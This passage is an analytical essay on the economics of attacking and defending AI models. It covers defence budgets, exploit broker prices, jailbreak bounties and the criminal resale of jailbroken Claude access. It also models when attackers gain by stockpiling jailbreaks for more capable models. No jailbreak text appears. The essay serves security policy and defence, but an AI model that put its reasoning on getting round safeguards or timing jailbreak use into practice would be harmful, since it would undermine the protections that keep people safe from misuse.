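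Gordon and Loeb's model also ignores how attackers respond. In the contest model with both exponents at 1, an attack succeeds with probability A/(A + D). This is Gordon and Loeb's first function with v = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/A, so a larger attack budget makes each dollar of defense less effective. The developer's best budget is √(A × L) − A. With L at 16, this gives:

| Attacker's budget | Developer's best budget | Attacks succeed |
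|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 16 | 0 | 100% |

As the attacker's budget grows, the developer first spends more on defense and then less, until defense is no longer worth paying for. Cheaper attacks could therefore lead some companies to cut their security budgets. A developer facing this might do better to withhold the model, but the formula does not include that option.

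### When someone else bears the harm

A company that follows any of these formulas counts only its own losses. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos credit Anderson with founding security economics by showing that security often fails because of bad incentives, not only for technical reasons. Companies sell vulnerable products because other people bear much of the losses when attackers exploit those products.

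Suppose jailbreaks of a model would cause $25 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $4 million through lawsuits and lost customers. With the same function and values of α and β as in the $5 million example, the developer would do best to spend $1 million, which halves the expected harm to $12.5 million. A developer that bore the full $25 million would spend $4 million and reduce the expected harm to $5 million, while one that bore less than $1 million would spend nothing.

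The gap is probably smaller for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the developer's own customer, who may complain or leave. The victims of a cyberattack planned with a jailbroken model may never learn which model the attacker used.

A company's incentive to spend on defense also depends on how its efforts combine with those of other companies. The economist Hal Varian distinguished cases in which security depends on the total effort, the best effort or the weakest effort. When security depends on the best effort, each company is tempted to let another one pay for it. The same temptation arises when developers share the attacks they discover, because one developer's report of a jailbreak can help all of them.

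Misuse of AI models is often a weakest-link problem. Suppose three developers have equally capable models that cost $14,000, $14,000 and $200 to break. An attacker who can use any of them pays $200. Doubling the cost of breaking the first model would not change that, but if the third developer raised the cost of breaking its model to $14,000, the attacker would pay 70 times as much.

The first developer could therefore prevent more misuse by paying for the third developer's safeguards than by improving its own, but few companies would want to help a competitor. A minimum standard for all developers would also strengthen the weakest link and make the third developer pay for it. Customers are unlikely to demand this, because they can't easily see what it costs to break a model and usually don't suffer when someone else misuses it.

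## What exploit prices and jailbreak bounties show

Customers could compare products more easily if each came with a trustworthy figure for the cost of breaking it. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it, and proposes that software companies measure it through a market by offering rewards.

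Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a working attack on a competitor's product, and someone delivers one. A criminal could have bought the attack for the same price, so the product's cost to break is at most $10,000. To show that its own product is stronger, the company offers $10,000 for each new flaw and fixes every one reported until the reports stop. If nobody expects to find another flaw for less than $10,000, its own product's cost to break is at least that much.

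A company that starts with a high reward will overpay for the easy flaws, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. A tester who can find a flaw for $2,000 can't hold out for $50,000, because someone who can find the same flaw for $5,000 would claim the reward first. The reward paid for the most recent flaws then gives an estimate of the cost to break. This measure is attractive partly because it captures results, which, as Ozment (2004) points out, a company's security efforts don't always produce.

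### Why a price can differ from the cost of discovery

If an exploit costs $200,000 to develop and is worth $3 million to a spy agency, it could sell for any price in between. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, list five things that determine the price: how useful the flaw is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the sale is exclusive, the legal risks, and what alternatives the buyer has. Development cost limits the supply but doesn't set the price by itself.

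Buyers also pay for secrecy. DeSombre Bernsen writes in *Crash, Exploit and Burn* (2025) that American agencies demand so much accuracy, trust and stealth that they buy too many expensive exploits. She told the Lawfare podcast that middlemen add their own markups and may sell to other middlemen.

An exploit loses most of its value once the software company fixes the flaw. Exploits last about seven years on average, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, but a quarter last less than a year and a half.

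Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 to an agency for every month it works. If such exploits last a year on average, the agency should pay up to $1.2 million for one. If the software company gets better at detecting attacks and the average life falls to four months, the agency should pay no more than $400,000. Better defense can therefore lower the price of an exploit, even if finding one costs as much as before.

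### What brokers and software companies offer

Exploit brokers buy attacks from researchers and sell them, mostly to governments. Zerodium was the first to publish a full price list, in 2015, and closed in 2025. Crowdfense, a Dubai broker, advertised prices in 2024. The table shows the brokers' highest offers for attacks that take over a phone or browser, and estimated market prices for 2012. Most of the figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled, so they are best treated as approximate.

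| Year and source | iPhone | Android | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, market estimates | $100,000–$250,000 | $30,000–$60,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
| 2015, Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 2019, Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 2024, Crowdfense | $5–7 million | up to $5 million | up to $3 million |

Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022), in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, estimated that one broker's maximum prices rose by 44% a year, doubling about every 23 months. That rate may not hold for other brokers or later years. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for an iPhone attack in 2019 and up to $7 million in 2024, a rise of about 18% a year.

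These prices are offers, and actual payments can be much smaller. Dellago and colleagues estimated that between 400 and 1,500 people sold exploits to the broker they studied and made only about $5,500 to $20,800 a year from those sales. The Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for a phone attack, though CPO Magazine reports that its range started at $200,000. In a case that reached an American court, it paid $1.3 million for eight exploits that a defense contractor's manager had stolen, or about $160,000 each. The $20 million offer may still have been genuine, because the eight exploits may not have been complete phone attacks, and a thief can accept a low price when someone else paid for the development.

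Software companies also buy flaws so they can fix them. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for attacks as sophisticated as commercial spyware. Bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Google's total could have risen because it paid more per flaw or received more reports.

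Schechter's method works best when the software company outbids everyone else. A researcher may accept less from the company to avoid legal trouble and get public credit, but a criminal seller might not. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that prices on one criminal market matched or exceeded what legitimate buyers paid.

### What rising prices say about defense

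Exploit prices have probably risen because phones and browsers have become harder to attack. According to Pesoli and colleagues, people in the industry say that exploits now take more time and are more complex. Google has seen spyware companies expand their exploit chains, which combine several flaws, to get past newer protections. If an attack that once needed one flaw now needs four, its cost could quadruple even if each flaw is as easy to find as before.

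But prices also rise when more governments want to buy, and a broker may advertise a large sum to attract attention. The former exploit broker known as the grugq writes in *Russian 0day thirst traps* that attempts to interpret public prices are mostly speculation.

Even if prices followed costs exactly, they wouldn't show who gains more from equal spending. The top iPhone offer rose 14-fold between 2015 and 2024. The attack-defense slope, measured in dollars, would be about 1.6 if Apple's spending on iPhone security rose fivefold over the same period, and about 0.7 if it rose fiftyfold. Apple doesn't publish this spending, so the price rise is compatible with either side having the advantage.

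When one target is expensive to exploit, attackers can also switch to another. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* argues that flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an organization's network to the internet, are cheap for the access they provide. Attackers can also buy stolen passwords. A company whose staff all have well-protected phones may therefore be no safer overall.

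### Whether AI has made exploits cheaper

AI has reduced the cost of finding possible flaws. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview, which produced several dozen findings in the OpenBSD operating system. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that this is at most $417 to $833 per finding if "several dozen" means 24 to 48. The run that found the best-known flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $50 isn't the expected cost of finding it.

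Turning a finding into a confirmed vulnerability or a working exploit costs more. In an earlier project with Mozilla, Anthropic submitted 112 reports on Firefox, of which 22 described real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking such reports by hand would cost $5,600 to $56,000, at least as much as the AI cost. Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to build exploits. Two worked, but only in a test version of the browser without some of its protections. The resulting cost of about $2,000 per exploit isn't comparable with the $3 million offered for a reliable attack on Chrome.

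The evidence published in 2026 is mostly about these production costs, and it doesn't show that exploit prices have fallen. Pesoli and colleagues expect unverified reports to get cheaper, while reliable attacks that work against real targets keep a separate, higher price. DarkSword, an advanced iPhone exploit, may be a sign of wider access. Shaheen, Shively and colleagues (2026) report in *New iOS Exploit "DarkSword" and a New Era of Mobile Security* that several groups used it broadly instead of saving it for selected targets, and that its design shows signs of AI assistance, but they give no price.

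AI could push exploit prices in either direction. Attackers can find flaws more cheaply, which should lower prices, but companies like Mozilla can remove hundreds of flaws at a time, which makes the remaining ones scarcer. Faster repairs also shorten an exploit's useful life, which should reduce what buyers pay. Prices could therefore stay the same even if attack and defense both changed a lot.

### Awards for jailbreaks

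AI companies have offered much less for jailbreaks than brokers offer for phone exploits. When Anthropic publicly tested its classifiers in February 2025, it promised $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight forbidden questions, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It paid out $55,000. That May, it started a new program that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Later in 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose universal jailbreak got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry.

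These awards are a poor measure of the cost to break a model, but they are at least real offers of money. The figures of under $300 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are estimated search costs that no buyer has paid.

A claimed award puts an upper limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak only if the winner was working for profit. Participants in Anthropic's public test spent about 3,700 hours on it, so the $55,000 in awards works out to about $15 an hour. At $100 an hour, their time would have cost $370,000. Many of them probably took part for fun or reputation, and a criminal can't count on finding such cheap labor. But people who failed spent most of those hours, and a criminal with one very skilled helper wouldn't need to pay for that time.

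An unclaimed award can also make jailbreaks seem more expensive to find than they are. Schechter's lower limit depends on paying for every new flaw, but many jailbreak awards go only to the first person to succeed. A team that expects nine equally good rivals has a one-in-ten chance of winning $25,000, so entering is worth $2,500 to it. If a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and every team makes the same calculation, the award may go unclaimed even though it is five times the cost.

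Some skilled people may also be unable to enter bounty programs. Companies often restrict bounties on dangerous subjects to approved participants, and outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic opened a program on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks.

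Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, the site of its public competitions, in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The total doesn't give a price per attack, because that depends on how many working attacks contestants find. The average would be $1,000 for 300 attacks and $100 for 3,000.

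Changes in who can compete may be more informative. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking AI agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If that continues, contests will have to pay more for the same amount of testing, partly because testers will be scarcer, which will also make it harder for criminals to hire one.

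### Criminal resale

Criminals have begun to sell products that depend on jailbroken models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a seller called Trim who posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language forum in March 2026. By June, Trim was marketing a tool that uses a jailbroken Claude model to scan websites for weaknesses, and was offering free access to the first 50 testers.

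Trim reported paying a reseller on Telegram $4 for a key to Claude. The payment covered only access to the model, so an attacker would still need a jailbreak. But keys this cheap weaken account bans, because a banned attacker can easily buy another.

Resale also separates the cost of finding a jailbreak from the cost of using one. If a seller spends $3,000 on a jailbreak and rents it to 100 customers, each needs to pay only $30 for the seller to break even. The customers need no skill at jailbreaking. Software criminals have used this model for years. In 2011 they could rent Blackhole, a well-known collection of exploits, for $1,500 a year, according to *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022).

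The risk of discovery limits how many customers a jailbreak seller can have. Every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, where monitoring may detect it. An exploit, by contrast, runs on the victim's device, and the company that made the software may never see it. A jailbreak sold to many customers should therefore stop working sooner.

### When a patched jailbreak comes back

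Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* reports that the price of an exploit drops sharply once a company patches the software flaw it uses. The exploit then works only on devices whose owners haven't installed the patch. The developer of a hosted language model, by contrast, can update it for everyone at once, but an attacker may be able to restore a jailbreak by rewording it.

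Suppose a new jailbreak and a new software flaw each cost $3,000 to find. The developer patches the jailbreak ten times, and the attacker restores it each time for $100, spending $4,000 in total. If each software patch forces the attacker to find a new flaw, ten patches bring the total to $33,000. A jailbreak technique can therefore keep much of its value after a patch if the buyer knows how to adapt it.

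This causes trouble for Schechter's method, in which the company pays for each new flaw until the reports stop. If an AI company pays $25,000 for every reworded jailbreak and testers can produce one for $100, the reports may never stop. If it pays only for new techniques, the reports may stop while cheap variations on old ones still work. Deciding what counts as new is also harder than with software, because nobody can point to the faulty line of code. Nobody has established whether language models have a finite number of weaknesses, either.

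### Why jailbreaks differ in value

A single price for "a jailbreak" would make little sense, because one may unlock a minor task and another a whole field of expert help. The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 scale, which Ferreira compares to the standard severity scores for software flaws, takes such differences into account. Anthropic had published its own draft scale for cyberattacks on June 30, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

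Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four qualities: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A company could set its awards the same way. If level 1 paid $1,000 and each level after that paid five times the one before, level 4 would pay $125,000.

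Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Such a jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and get the lowest overall level. A jailbreak for a leading model should similarly lose value when an open model can do the same work without a jailbreak.

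Severity and price can move in opposite directions. A jailbreak that is already public gets the top score on Anthropic's scale for how easily attackers can obtain it but would sell for little, while a secret one scores low on that measure and could sell for far more. Anthropic may also raise the severity level of a jailbreak it can't fix soon, and the price should then rise too, because the buyer can expect to use it for longer.

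### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

A jailbreak may also be worth more later than it is now. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of an attacker who can use a jailbreak today or save it for a more capable AI. The longer the attacker waits, the more likely the developer is to have blocked the jailbreak. If its chance of still working halves every h months, the chance after t months is 2^(−t/h).

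Meanwhile, AI models improve. The model assumes that the jailbreak gains one unit of value each time AI capability doubles, which happens every τ months. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, if it still worked. The expected value of waiting t months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

This is highest when

t = h / ln 2 − τ

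or at t = 0 if that number is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the time in which the length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Waiting then pays if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
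| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If attackers behave this way, tests and contests will make safeguards look stronger than they are, because the best jailbreaks won't appear in them. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

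The half-life is the hardest number to estimate, and jailbreaks may not decay smoothly. 0DIN's counts for three Claude models allow a rough estimate if we assume that every jailbreak that worked on one model had also worked on the previous one. On that assumption, 70% survived the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but only 12% survived the change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, though 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 was incomplete.

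Attackers may also have less to gain from waiting than the model assumes. If open models improve as fast as guarded ones, the advantage of jailbreaking a guarded model may not grow. Some attackers need money now or may be arrested before they can use a jailbreak they have saved. If the chance that an attacker is still operating halves every six months, and so does the chance that the jailbreak still works, the chance of both halves every three months, and waiting brings almost no benefit. If a few quiet uses are unlikely to expose the jailbreak, the attacker can also use it now and still have it later.

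To attract an attacker who can wait, a developer's award has to exceed the jailbreak's future value. A jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months that would earn $10,000 today is worth about $19,000 if saved. An award of $15,000 would attract an attacker who planned to use the jailbreak immediately, but not one prepared to wait a year. Raising the award over time, as Schechter suggested, could give finders another reason to delay reporting, unless they expect someone else to report the same jailbreak first.
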